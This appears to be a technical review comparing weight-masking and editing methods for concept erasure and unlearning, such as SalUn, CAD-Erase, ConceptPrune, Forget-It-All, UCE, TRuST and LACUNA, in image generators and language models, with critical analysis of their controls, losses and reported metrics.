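The 92% figure is less remarkable than it sounds, because the paper's breakdown of the mask by layer implies that these layers also contain about 94% of the weights. A random mask also falls mostly in the later layers for this reason. This alone may explain why the masks affect similar layers, without any special concentration of the gradient.

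To test their explanation, Habbati and colleagues froze the last group of layers and the classification layer and changed only the earlier layers, which contain 24.8% of the weights. The classifiers' accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0% and 4%. On CIFAR-100, however, prototype recovery stayed at 59.0%, compared with 25.5% for SalUn's mask. The linear probe detected the class about equally well in both cases.

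SalUn's mask lowered prototype recovery much more than the early-layer edit did, but so did a random mask. The choice of layers can therefore matter even when the choice of weights within them doesn't. A researcher who compared SalUn only with the early-layer edit might have credited SalUn's scores with a benefit that came from editing the later layers.

How the experiment relabelled pictures may also have contributed to the high recovery on CIFAR-10. According to the paper, each picture of the forgotten class received a random wrong label. But after unlearning, the model classified most airplanes as automobiles, automobiles as birds, birds as cats, and so on up to trucks, which it classified as airplanes. This is the order in which CIFAR-10 lists its classes, although Habbati and colleagues attribute the pattern to the geometry of the features. The pattern appeared with SalUn's mask, with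 a random mask and with no mask. In CIFAR-100, the model also mistook several classes for the next one in alphabetical order, such as apples for aquarium fish, lions for lizards, and pears for pickup trucks.

Random labels wouldn't produce this pattern, so the experiment probably gave each forgotten class the label of the next one. The comparison between masks is still fair if all the runs used the same labels. But a model that learns to call every cat a deer can keep cats grouped together and just rename the group. This would make the class easy to recover, whereas labels spread over nine other classes might have broken up the group more. The labels may therefore partly explain the high recovery after unlearning.

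### What is missing for image generators

Habbati and colleagues limit their conclusions to class unlearning with ResNet-18 on these two datasets, and they say their results don't challenge what SalUn achieves in image generators. They measure how easily one can recover a forgotten class, not image quality. Even if a mask doesn't remove a concept more thoroughly, it might still help protect the retained concepts, which is the main reason to restrict an edit.

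The diffusion studies do not settle this question. Nguyen and colleagues compare CAD with four other erasing methods, and Mansi and colleagues compare TRuST with many others, but neither comparison includes the same edit on an equal number of randomly chosen weights. Nguyen and colleagues did set randomly chosen weights to zero 1,000 times to check their linear estimate, but they report the effect on $J$, not on pictures. Generating pictures from some of those edited models would have provided a basic control and taken only a few sampling runs.

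A random mask can also be too weak as a control. CAD's score multiplies by the weight, so the weights it selects are probably larger than average, and zeroing them changes the model more than zeroing the same number of random ones. If the random edit has no effect, the selected weights may carry the concept or may just be larger. A fairer control would draw random weights of similar size from the same layers. CAD's results on other objects already rule out size as the whole explanation, since zeroing generally large weights would not affect one object and spare the other nine.

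Retraining needs different controls because SalUn's selected weights can move in any direction and by different amounts. A fair comparison would retrain the model once with SalUn's mask and once with a random mask, using the same loss, data and number of steps, and measure both removal of the concept and damage to the retained ones. If the random mask also removed the concept but did more damage, the scores used to select the weights would still be useful. If it did equally well on both measures, the benefit would come from limiting how many weights can change.

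### Language models with a known storage place

Research on language models has gone further in distinguishing where a fact is stored from where to edit it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) compared how strongly causal tracing linked a fact to a layer with how well editing that layer changed the fact, and found that tracing was a poor guide to where to edit. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee et al., 2025) examined the same question for removing knowledge. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset et al., 2026) summarises both studies as showing that success in editing or unlearning does not causally depend on targeting the weights that localisation methods select.

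One reason may be that an edit can act anywhere between the stored information and the output. If a fact sits in an early layer, a change to a later layer can still stop the model from stating it. Or the localisation methods may have been wrong about where the facts are. These explanations are hard to tell apart in an ordinary model, because nobody knows where the facts are actually stored. Using one localisation method to judge another would only show whether the two agree.

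Boglioni and colleagues avoid this by deciding in advance which weights will store the information. They took two language models from the OLMo family, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, and trained them further on ordinary text mixed with the personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups, three to be forgotten and three to be retained, and assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text could change all of them. For the tests, they kept only people whose details, such as email addresses and phone numbers, the models had memorised.

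They then measured how well unlearning methods found the right weights. They scored each weight by how the method changed it, then calculated localisation precision, the probability that a random weight from the forget groups scores higher than a random weight from elsewhere. A precision of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They tried several ways of scoring the changes and used the one that worked best for each method.

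They tested three existing methods. AlphaEdit edits feed-forward layers that earlier causal tracing had linked to facts, MemFlex uses gradients to choose which modules to edit, and SimNPO retrains the model with a loss that discourages the unwanted answers. For comparison, they built OracleGrad, which knows the correct weights and changes only those. It makes the model worse on the data to forget and better on the data to retain. The results for email addresses were:

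| Method | Localisation precision, 1B | Forgotten text still reproduced, 1B | Forgotten text still reproduced, 7B | Change in general knowledge score, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 37.1% | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 1.6% | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 9.8% | −28.8 |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6% | 1.6% | −1.5 |

The middle columns show the share of correct-answer tokens that the model still produced. The last column shows the change on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test.

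The existing methods were barely better than chance at finding the right weights, yet some removed most of the answers. On the larger model, MemFlex matched OracleGrad on the forgotten text despite a precision of 0.5. A method can therefore suppress information without editing the weights that learned it, which tests on ordinary models could not establish.

Precision may still make the removal last longer. Boglioni and colleagues retrained the unlearned models on the details of other people, then asked about the forgotten people, making up to 200 attempts. Many of the forgotten email addresses came back in the models edited with AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer with SimNPO and fewest with OracleGrad. But for phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO resisted this attack as well as OracleGrad did, and the larger model leaked no phone numbers after editing with MemFlex.

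Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise targeting can make unlearning more robust. But OracleGrad differs from the other methods in both its loss and its mask. Without running the same loss on all weights and on a random mask of the same size, one can't tell how much of the improvement comes from choosing the right weights. The setup also favours precise edits more than an ordinary model would. The details to forget were learned in different weights from the details to retain, so OracleGrad could change the weights storing one group without touching those storing the other, and this separation isn't guaranteed for concepts in an image generator.

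The storage location is also artificial, because normal training doesn't confine a person's email address to a random 5% of the weights. When Boglioni and colleagues tried 1% or 2%, neither model memorised enough of the details to be usable. This doesn't contradict CAD's masks of 0.1%, since learning something may take many more weights than must be removed to disrupt it. The size of an erasing mask therefore may not show how many weights store the information.

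Researchers could also use LACUNA to test influence scores more directly. Its precision measure is based on which weights an unlearning method changed, and a method can change the wrong weights even if a good score for finding the right ones exists. Ranking the weights of LACUNA's models by gradient size or by $w\cdot g$, and comparing the ranking with the known mask, would show whether such scores can find where information was learned. Researchers could run the same test on an image generator by teaching it invented objects through a known set of weights.

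*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) finds more support for localisation, but only for one kind. It compares components found by tracing their effect on the output with components identified by their role in looking up a fact. Restricting unlearning to the lookup components made the removal more robust to changes in question format and to further training aimed at restoring the facts. SalUn, CAD and TRuST are closer to the output-based kind, because their scores measure how much a weight affects a prediction or a picture without identifying what the weight does.

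## Setting the selected weights to zero

The simplest way to use a mask is to set every selected weight to zero and leave the others unchanged. There is no further training to make up for a bad selection, so the result depends directly on which weights the scores select. ConceptPrune, Forget-It-All and CAD-Erase (the version of CAD that removes concepts) edit the model this way.

### How the three methods work

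ConceptPrune compares activations for prompts with and without the concept, and edits only the second matrix of each of the 16 feed-forward layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Chavhan and colleagues merge the masks from roughly the first ten denoising steps and set every weight selected by the merged mask to zero. They estimate that this removes about 0.12% of the model's weights, roughly a million.

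For CAD-Erase, Nguyen and colleagues zero the weights with the highest positive scores, but cap the share zeroed in any row of a matrix. In total, they zero 0.1% of the weights to erase an object and 0.075% to erase nudity. CAD can score any linear layer, but the main results for objects probably come from the feed-forward layers alone, because they exactly match the feed-forward figures in a separate comparison of layer types.

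Deng and colleagues usually collect activations for Forget-It-All only during the first ten steps. They zero the weights in the masks for the target concepts, except those that many of the masks share. They report that the zeroed weights make up less than 0.3% of the model.

All three methods are fast compared with retraining. CAD-Erase took 66 seconds to remove an object. On the same type of GPU, ESD, a 2023 method that fine-tunes the model to steer away from a concept, took 95 minutes. For Forget-It-All, Deng and colleagues report 11 seconds and 3 GB of memory per concept in one table but 86 seconds and 6.9 GB in another.

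The edited model runs at its original speed and has no switch that turns the concept back on. Chavhan and colleagues therefore call the removal permanent, in contrast to safeguards that a user could remove, such as those that rewrite the prompt's tokens. "Permanent" is too strong, because the original Stable Diffusion weights are public and *Roots Beneath the Cut* (2026) reports that concepts removed by ConceptPrune can partly return.

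### ConceptPrune in later tests

In 2024, ConceptPrune looked slightly better than the best alternative, UCE, which edits cross-attention. Chavhan and colleagues removed ten objects one at a time and had an image classifier judge the pictures. On average, it recognised the removed object in 1.8% of them and the other objects in 80.4%. UCE's figures were 2.7% and 80.2%.

Nguyen and colleagues later ran ConceptPrune on the same ten objects and got much worse results, with averages of 13.3% for the removed object and 66.0% for the others. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 instead of 1.5. They also had to choose how consistently a weight must qualify over the early steps to be zeroed, because the ConceptPrune paper doesn't describe this setting. A stricter rule zeroes fewer weights, which could explain the weaker removal but not the greater damage to the other objects. The evaluations probably differed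 too, because one of the 2024 averages for retained objects is 98.6%, while the unedited model's comparable averages in the later tests are all 86.1% or lower.

Chavhan and colleagues also used the method to change the gender of people in pictures. They removed "male" weights to get women and "female" weights to get men, and tested prompts for 35 professions. The gender changed in 87% of cases on average, but sometimes the person disappeared from the picture, apparently because the weights that determine a person's gender also help to draw the person.

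### Comparison with edits that score no weights

UCE (Unified Concept Editing) is a useful comparison because it doesn't look for influential weights. It rewrites the key and value matrices in every cross-attention layer so that the target's words produce the output that other words would. Nguyen and colleagues tested it alongside CAD-Erase on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 500 images per object. The figures are the percentages of images in which a classifier recognised the requested object.

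| Object removed | Target, unedited | Target, CAD-Erase | Target, UCE | Others, unedited | Others, CAD-Erase | Others, UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassette player | 7.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 86.1 | 80.1 | 89.1 |
| Chain saw | 69.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 79.2 | 69.2 | 75.7 |
| Church | 76.2 | 1.6 | 15.2 | 78.4 | 73.5 | 80.2 |
| English springer | 93.8 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 76.4 | 71.9 | 78.0 |
| French horn | 98.6 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 75.9 | 70.9 | 74.3 |
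| Garbage truck | 85.6 | 3.8 | 15.6 | 77.4 | 63.7 | 77.5 |
| Gas pump | 79.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 78.1 | 67.7 | 79.0 |
| Golf ball | 95.8 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 76.2 | 73.3 | 78.8 |
| Parachute | 96.2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 76.2 | 68.9 | 77.9 |
| Tench | 80.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 77.9 | 72.7 | 78.6 |
| Average | 78.2 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 78.2 | 71.2 | 78.9 |

CAD-Erase removed every object almost completely, but it lowered recognition of the other objects by 3 to 14 points in all ten cases. UCE did not fully remove churches and garbage trucks, but it kept recognition of the other objects closer to the original level in every case.

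RECE, which further edits a model already edited by UCE, combined the two advantages, with average recognition of 0.1% for the target and 77.8% for the others. However, public RECE models existed for only five of the ten objects, and the table repeats UCE's figures for the other five. When garbage trucks were the target, RECE's own model cut recognition of the other objects to 65.4%, nearly as low as CAD-Erase did.

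Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge the side effects and suggest that some of the removed weights serve several concepts. When they varied the number of zeroed weights, accuracy on other objects dropped only after accuracy on the target had almost reached zero. This suggests that the concepts are partly localised and that a smaller mask might have spared some of the other objects. The method zeroed 0.1% of the weights for each of the ten objects, whether or not it needed that many.

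The comparison gives the same result for artists' styles. Nguyen and colleagues compared pictures from before and after the edit using LPIPS, which measures how different two pictures look. Averaged over five artists, CAD-Erase and RECE changed the target artist's pictures by almost the same amount (0.245 and 0.240), but CAD-Erase changed other artists' pictures more (0.112, against 0.099). This is partly because erasing one artist's style also affects similar styles.

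### Why editing more weights can do less damage

CAD-Erase zeroes fewer than a million weights, whereas UCE can change all of the roughly 19 million in the cross-attention key and value matrices. If damage depended mainly on how many weights an edit changes, UCE should have done much worse.

A simplified version of UCE's calculation helps to explain why it didn't. Let $W$ be a key or value matrix, $c$ the text vector for the target, and $v$ the output that $c$ should produce instead. The new matrix $W'$ minimises

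$$\|W'c-v\|^2+\lambda\|W'-W\|^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly to keep the old matrix. This has an exact solution, which takes no training to find:

$$W'=W+\frac{(v-Wc)\,c^\top}{\lambda+\|c\|^2}$$

Nearly every entry of $W$ changes. But for another text vector $c'$, the output changes by

$$(W'-W)\,c'=\frac{c\cdot c'}{\lambda+\|c\|^2}\,(v-Wc)$$

which is zero if $c$ and $c'$ are at right angles. The edit is spread over the whole matrix and yet affects only prompts whose text vectors overlap with the target's. UCE can also include a list of concepts whose outputs should stay the same.

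Zeroing a weight $W_{ij}$ changes a single entry, but it subtracts $W_{ij}x_j$ from output $i$ whenever $x_j$ isn't zero, whatever the prompt. An edit to very few weights can therefore affect the model's behavior on many prompts.

This may also explain why the choice of layer matters so much when zeroing weights. When Nguyen and colleagues applied CAD-Erase to cross-attention instead of the feed-forward layers, the average was 25.4% for the target and fell to 42.3% for the other objects. In self-attention the figures were 5.3% and 58.0%. They conclude that the weights outside the feed-forward layers are highly entangled, but UCE edits cross-attention and spares the other objects, so the problem is more likely the zeroing. Each coordinate of a text vector is usually nonzero for every word, so zeroing a weight there affects every prompt, whereas many hidden units in a feed-forward layer are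 nearly inactive unless the picture contains certain things.

UCE's advantage doesn't hold on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where the average for other objects was 81.0% before editing, 78.9% after CAD-Erase, 73.0% after UCE and 67.9% after RECE. However, CAD-Erase also removed less, leaving churches recognisable in 38% of pictures, compared with 23.2% for UCE. In another test of object removal, *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that UCE preserved other objects especially poorly. Novello and Tonello (2026), in *Empty SPACE*, report that edits of this kind become less effective in the larger Stable Diffusion XL. To address this, they use a calculated edit that also makes the cross-attention parameters 80–90% sparse, and they found that it removed concepts better than edits without sparsity.

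Setting fewer weights to zero may reduce the damage, but the number of weights is a poor guide to it. It matters more how much the edit changes the outputs for other prompts, which an influence score for the target concept doesn't measure.

### Removing several concepts at once

Damage adds up when many concepts are removed from one model. In their January 2026 paper on Forget-It-All, Deng and colleagues removed all ten objects from Stable Diffusion 1.5 together, and in a separate test removed five and kept the other five. They compared their method with ConceptPrune, UCE, SalUn, and MACE, which trains a small add-on module for each concept and merges the modules into the model.

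| Method | Ten removed: target accuracy | Ten removed: CLIP score | Five removed: target accuracy | Five removed: accuracy on the five kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 90.3% | 31.42 | – | – |
| Forget-It-All | 1.9% | 29.56 | 2.1% | 76.7% |
| ConceptPrune | 7.3% | 27.93 | 2.7% | 52.4% |
| UCE | 8.6% | 29.25 | 5.5% | 71.9% |
| SalUn | 23.2% | 29.93 | 22.3% | 77.4% |
| MACE | 78.2% | 31.05 | 58.5% | 78.2% |

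Forget-It-All removed the most in both tests, and it kept far more than ConceptPrune did. It also did better than UCE on all four measures, which CAD-Erase did not do in the single-object tests.

The last column is harder to interpret because it has no figure for the unedited model. In the ten-object test, the unedited model averaged 94.3% on the same five objects. If that baseline applies here, Forget-It-All lowered the retained objects' average by about 18 points. But MACE's pictures contained a recognisable golf ball 94.6% of the time when it was supposed to remove golf balls, and only 81.2% when it was supposed to keep them. That makes little sense unless the two tests used different settings, so the real drop could be much smaller.

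Deng and colleagues also chose the size of the mask separately for each object, raising the limit when the first attempt left the object recognisable. The limit was 0.7% of the weights in a row or layer for seven objects, and 3% for parachutes, golf balls and gas pumps. ConceptPrune, with its fixed 2%, had removed those three least well in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues. Some of Forget-It-All's lead over ConceptPrune may therefore come from this tuning rather than from better scoring of the weights.

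In a test with ten objects, zeroing every selected weight gave a target accuracy of 1.6% and a CLIP score of 28.32. Sparing the weights that appeared in at least six masks raised the CLIP score to 29.46 and target accuracy only to 1.9%. By the paper's count, this protected 1,348 of 207,571 selected weights, so zeroing fewer than 1% of the selected weights caused more than a third of the drop in CLIP score. Sparing the 6,014 weights that appeared in at least four masks raised target accuracy to 5.2% and the CLIP score only slightly more, to 29.78.

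The choice of layer mattered here too, but the pattern differed from CAD's. Zeroing weights in the cross-attention value matrices left 73.4% of the targets recognisable, and the CLIP score stayed at 30.83. Zeroing weights in the self-attention matrices removed even fewer targets. Few of the attention weights selected using Forget-It-All's scores were thus necessary for the objects, whereas CAD's scores selected attention weights that many objects needed. Layers that seemed "entangled" with CAD seemed almost irrelevant with Forget-It-All, so neither result describes the layers independently of the scoring method.

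When erasing five painters at once, Forget-It-All lowered the average CLIP score on prompts naming the artist from 42.10 to 27.45, slightly below ConceptPrune's 27.90. FID on ordinary prompts rose from 14.5 to 16.7. Deng and colleagues also report the share of pictures whose CLIP score fell at all, which is 83.4% for their method, but these shares are hard to reconcile with the averages. ESD lowered the average by 8.5 points with a share of only 39.2%, so the scores that fell would have had to fall by about 22 points on average.

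The method also worked on Stable Diffusion XL, where the average accuracy on ten removed objects was 3.2%, against 12.6% for UCE. Deng and colleagues estimate that image quality remains acceptable for up to 45 removed objects, but they expect it to degrade when the number reaches the hundreds, because removing each additional concept means setting more weights to zero.

### Learning which weights to zero

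A mask can also come from training. Yang, Cao and Xu (2024), in *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models*, first looked for concept neurons, their term for units with activations rather than single weights. They compared the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 with an ESD-edited version and picked the units in each layer whose activation had fallen most.

They decided against zeroing these units because a unit may respond to several concepts or to something general, such as a colour or a material. They tested this concern on nudity by zeroing the top unit in each layer of the ESD model. This removed more nudity than ESD alone, but it raised FID on ordinary prompts from 14.32 to 17.31. The learned mask removed even more nudity, with an FID of 13.60.

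To learn the mask, Yang and colleagues keep the original weights $\theta$ fixed and multiply each one by a number between 0 and 1:

$$M_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10m_i}}$$

Each $m_i$ starts at 1, which makes $M_i$ almost exactly 1. They then adjust the values of $m$ to minimise a standard unlearning loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon_{\theta\odot M}(z_t,t,c)-y\|^2$$

Here $\theta\odot M$ is the model with every weight multiplied by its mask value. With the loss from ESD, the goal $y$ comes from the unedited model:

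$$y=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

For $\eta>0$, this moves the prediction past the unprompted one and away from the concept. After 250 training steps, Yang and colleagues zero every weight whose $M_i$ is 0.5 or less.

The mask values work much like the gates in Cones. The first training step depends on each weight times its gradient, the same product that CAD uses. Later steps also reflect curvature and interactions between weights, which CAD's single score misses. Training also determines how many weights to remove. For nudity, the final mask zeroed 0.0012% of the weights, or around 10,000, roughly 60 times fewer than CAD-Erase.

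Zeroing a few thousand selected weights may only block a concept that the model stores elsewhere. Yang and colleagues also zeroed the smallest 10% of all weights, either before or after running ESD, and this improved removal too, although those weights had no special connection to nudity. The learned mask worked better and zeroed far fewer weights, but they didn't test a random mask of the same size.

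With ordinary prompts, the learned mask had no clear advantage over UCE at removing objects. It removed garbage trucks from 100% of pictures, compared with 98% for UCE, but churches from only 88%, compared with 94%.

Because the original weights don't change, an operator can store the mask as a small separate file and restore the concept by leaving the mask out. This is convenient for a company that runs the model on its own servers. A company that gives the model away would have to apply the mask first and publish only the masked weights.

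### Nudity counts in three papers

All three later studies removed nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used NudeNet to count exposed body parts in images generated from the I2P prompts, so their results should be comparable.

| Model | Nguyen and colleagues | Deng and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 798 | 743 | 817 |
| UCE | 229 | 182 | 242 |
| ESD | 88 | 315 | 122 |
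| ConceptPrune | 62 | 148 | – |
| CAD-Erase | 43 | – | – |
| Forget-It-All | – | 32 | – |
| Learned mask (with ESD's loss) | – | – | 19 |

Each new method beat the older ones in its own paper. But ESD's count varies from 88 to 315 and ConceptPrune's from 62 to 148, so the differences between 43, 32 and 19 don't show which of the three newest methods is best. All three remove most of what NudeNet detects.

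The totals make the removal look more complete than it is, because armpits, bellies and feet account for about half of the original detections. CAD-Erase cut detections of female breasts from 271 to 6. Detections of male genitalia fell only from 18 to 13 with CAD-Erase, and rose from 7 to 8 with Forget-It-All. All but one of the methods in these two studies left at least two detections of male genitalia, so some may be detector errors.

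On ordinary prompts, CAD-Erase barely changed the CLIP score, from 31.32 to 31.30, and improved FID from 14.13 to 12.44. The edit only deletes weights, so it is unlikely to have made the model better at drawing in general. It may instead have made the pictures more like the real photographs used to calculate FID, for instance by making them less stylised. The lower FID therefore doesn't mean that the edit left everything else unchanged.

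CAD-Erase was less effective in other versions of Stable Diffusion than in version 1.4. In version 2.1, it cut nudity detections from 761 to 277. RECE cut them to 18 but clearly reduced image quality, raising FID from 12.86 to 15.76. With at most 0.03% of the weights zeroed, CAD-Erase cut detections from 748 to 95 in Stable Diffusion XL and from 514 to 157 in version 3.5, which uses a diffusion transformer instead of a U-Net. The CLIP score in version 3.5 also fell from 32.08 to 30.63, so the edit left more nudity and harmed ordinary pictures more than it did in version 1.4.

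## Retraining only the selected weights

Zeroing gives every selected weight the same new value, whereas retraining lets each one take any value. The mask then decides only which weights may move, and a loss decides where they go. If $m$ is a mask of ones and zeros, $\eta$ the learning rate and $L$ the loss, one step of masked fine-tuning is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,m\odot\nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

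where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, so weights with $m_i=0$ keep their original values. A poor loss can ruin a model even with a good mask, and a good loss may succeed with almost any mask. It takes separate tests of the two to find out which one made a method work.

### SalUn's wrong labels

SalUn computes its mask once and then trains the selected weights on wrong answers. For an image classifier, Fan and colleagues minimise

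$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f,\;y'\neq y}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y')\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the usual classification loss. The first term teaches the model a random wrong label $y'$ for each picture it should forget. The second keeps its answers correct on the retained data $D_r$, and $\alpha$ sets the balance.

For an image generator, a different prompt takes the place of the wrong label:

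$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c')-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\|^2+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_r)\|^2$$

Here $z_t$ is a noised picture of the concept, $c$ is its prompt, $c'$ is another prompt and $c_r$ is the prompt of a retained picture. Once the first term is small, the prompt "parachute" has about the same effect on the predicted noise as another prompt, such as "church".

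As written, this formula has unwanted solutions. The model being edited makes both predictions in the first term, so training can move the "church" prediction towards the "parachute" one as well as the reverse. A model that ignored its prompts would also reduce that term to zero. The second term discourages both outcomes by penalising errors on retained pictures with their own prompts. An implementation could also treat the prediction for $c'$ as a constant.

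Classifier results from 2023 are good evidence for restricting the edit to selected weights. When a classifier had to forget a random 10% of its CIFAR-10 training pictures, random labelling without a mask differed from a retrained model by 7.15 percentage points on average, while SalUn, which uses a mask, differed by 1.15. Most of that gap came from a membership inference test, which checks whether an attacker can tell that a picture was in the training set. On this test, the unmasked version differed from the retrained model by 24.5 points and SalUn by 1.5. Both methods took about 2.7 minutes, which suggests they trained on similar amounts of data and the mask made the difference. But this comparison doesn't show whether a different half of the weights would have worked as well.

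Fan and colleagues removed ten objects from Stable Diffusion, one at a time. A classifier failed to find the object in 99.8% of the pictures after SalUn, 99.4% after ESD and 42.5% after Forget-Me-Not, which fine-tunes the model to reduce attention to the concept. The average FID for the other objects was 1.22, 1.49 and 1.30, respectively. SalUn also left the fewest nudity detections of the three on the I2P prompts. The only test of a random mask in a generator is a set of sample pictures from a small CIFAR-10 model, where the mask produced noise for "airplane" and worse pictures of several other classes.

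SalUn did less well in later tests with other prompts and detectors. Li and colleagues found that it removed the tench from 99.5% of pictures but Van Gogh's style from only 75.5%. Its side effects also depended on the concept. The unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 had a CLIP score of 25.75 on ordinary prompts. The score was between 25.8 and 26.2 after SalUn removed an object or Van Gogh's style, but fell to 23.05 after it removed nudity.

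### How TRuST trains

TRuST has no substitute prompt and no wrong labels. It tries to make the model depend less on the weights that currently influence the concept. Mansi and colleagues repeat these steps:

1. Generate pictures from the concept's prompt and compute the mask from the gradient of their CLIP score.
2. Compute a loss that combines an unlearning term with a preservation term.
3. Take one gradient step, with a learning rate of 0.0001, that changes only the selected weights.

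The next step starts with a new mask. A weight that drops out of the mask keeps the changes it has already received, so the final edit covers every weight that was selected at any point.

The preservation term is the ordinary training loss on pictures of concepts $c_p$ that the model should still draw:

$$L_{\text{prev}}=\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_p)\|^2$$

The pictures come from MS COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs. Mansi and colleagues give the number of pictures as 1,000 in one place and as 350, covering 80 concepts, in another.

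For the unlearning term, they offer two alternatives, the Concept Influence Penalty (CIP) and Concept Sensitivity Reduction (CSR).

### A penalty on the number of selected weights

CIP counts the weights in the mask and adds the count to the loss:

$$L_{\text{CIP}}=\beta\sum_i M_i(\theta)+L_{\text{prev}}$$

where $M_i$ is 1 if weight $i$ is in the mask and 0 otherwise, and $\beta$ is 0.001. The aim is for fewer and fewer weights to have a strong influence on the concept.

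The count is difficult to use with gradient descent, which relies on how the loss changes when a weight moves slightly, because such a move almost never changes the count. Suppose the threshold is 5 and a weight has a gradient of 7. A small update may lower that gradient to 6.9, but the weight is still counted. The count jumps only when a gradient crosses the threshold, and its derivative is zero everywhere else.

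Mansi and colleagues do not explain, in the paper or its appendix, what gives CIP a training signal. The preservation loss can't be the only source, because on its own it would give a gradient of zero and leave the model unchanged. Yet when they removed "Dog" with CIP alone in one test, the model changed enough that pictures of cats deteriorated too.

A common remedy is to replace the jump with a smooth curve, at least when computing the gradient. In CIP, however, the count depends on the gradient of the CLIP score, so differentiating it properly would take second derivatives through all of image generation, which would need a lot of memory. CIP's memory use peaked at 13.6 GB, which suggests it doesn't do this, since CSR peaked at 50 GB with second derivatives through only one network evaluation. The paper also gives an example value of 0.010 for the CIP term, which corresponds to exactly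 ten selected neurons, so the loss seems to be a plain count. The implementation may use a cruder shortcut to get a gradient, but it is unclear in which direction CIP pushes the weights.

Even an optimiser that could lower the count directly might not weaken the concept, because the threshold moves with the gradients. Suppose five out of 100 weights have a gradient of 10 and the others have 0. The threshold is then about 4.9, and all five count. If one of those five gradients rises to 100, the threshold rises to about 21.6 and only that weight counts. The penalty falls by 80%, although the concept now depends more strongly on these weights. Halving every gradient would leave the count unchanged. Mansi and colleagues show that the count drops sharply during training with CIP and more gradually with CSR, but these curves don't measure how much influence the weights lost.

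### A penalty on sensitivity

CSR reduces how strongly the predicted noise responds to changes in the weights:

$$L_{\text{CSR}}=\beta\log\left\|\frac{\partial\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)}{\partial\theta}\right\|+L_{\text{prev}}$$

A network with two weights in a row shows why this could remove a concept. If the output is $w_2w_1x$, its derivative is $w_2x$ with respect to $w_1$ and $w_1x$ with respect to $w_2$. For a given input $x$, training can lower both derivatives only by making both weights smaller, which also shrinks the output.

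A concept can be strong even where sensitivity is low. In cross-attention, suppose a location gives the word "parachute" a share $p$ of its attention. The derivative of $p$ with respect to the word's attention score is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99 or 0.01. A location that attends almost entirely to "parachute" is therefore as insensitive to small changes in the score as one that almost ignores the word. CSR removed concepts in practice, but its formula doesn't specify removal.

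The individual gradients are around $10^{-11}$, and the logarithm brings them into a usable range. It also makes the loss respond to proportional changes, since halving the gradient always lowers the logarithm by 0.69. The loss has no minimum, because the logarithm keeps falling as the gradient approaches zero. Only the preservation loss and the limited number of steps stop it from falling indefinitely.

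The sign of the reported loss is puzzling. The logarithm of $10^{-11}$ is about −25, so with $\beta=0.001$ the CSR term should be around −0.025, but Mansi and colleagues give an example value of +0.013. Their code may flip the sign or take the absolute value of the logarithm, but minimising either version would increase the sensitivity of the weights instead of reducing it.

### Training cost and image quality

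TRuST took 60 to 100 steps and less than an hour, while SalUn took 1,300 steps and two hours. TRuST also did less damage to ordinary pictures, as the next table shows for Mansi and colleagues' removal of nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.5. TIFA is the share of questions about a prompt's content that a vision-language model answers correctly from the picture.

| Model | FID change | CLIP score | TIFA |
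|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0 | 31.3 | 0.813 |
| TRuST (CIP) | 0.016 | 30.95 | 0.808 |
| TRuST (CSR) | 0.030 | 30.43 | 0.811 |
| MACE | 0.09 | 29.4 | 0.711 |
| UCE | 1.28 | 30.2 | 0.805 |
| ESD | 1.47 | 30.7 | 0.805 |
| SalUn | 27.31 | 26.2 | 0.735 |

The difference between 0.016 and 0.030 means little, because in the same paper's other tests of removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with TRuST, the FID changes were between 0.002 and 0.095. That variation is far too small to explain the gap between TRuST and SalUn, and SalUn's lower CLIP and TIFA scores also suggest that it did more damage. But in the tests by Li and colleagues, nudity was the only concept whose removal with SalUn clearly lowered the CLIP score, so the 27.31 probably overstates the damage SalUn does when it removes an object. FID also isn't enough on its own, since MACE barely changed it but had the lowest TIFA score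 in the table.

TRuST's low FID may partly reflect its training data. The preservation pictures and the photographs used to calculate FID both come from COCO, so training could make the model's pictures more like the reference set. Mansi and colleagues checked a related risk by training on 40 of the 80 COCO concepts and testing on the other 40. The CLIP score (maximum 1) fell from 0.310 to 0.305 for the concepts in the preservation set and from 0.309 to 0.307 for the others. TRuST evidently also protects concepts it doesn't train on, but both halves consist of COCO photographs, so the test doesn't rule out an advantage from training on COCO.

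Quality held up less well in other generators. Removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 2.1 raised FID by 4.79 with CIP and 3.24 with CSR. In SDXL-Turbo, a faster version of Stable Diffusion XL, the increases were 3.10 and 1.11.

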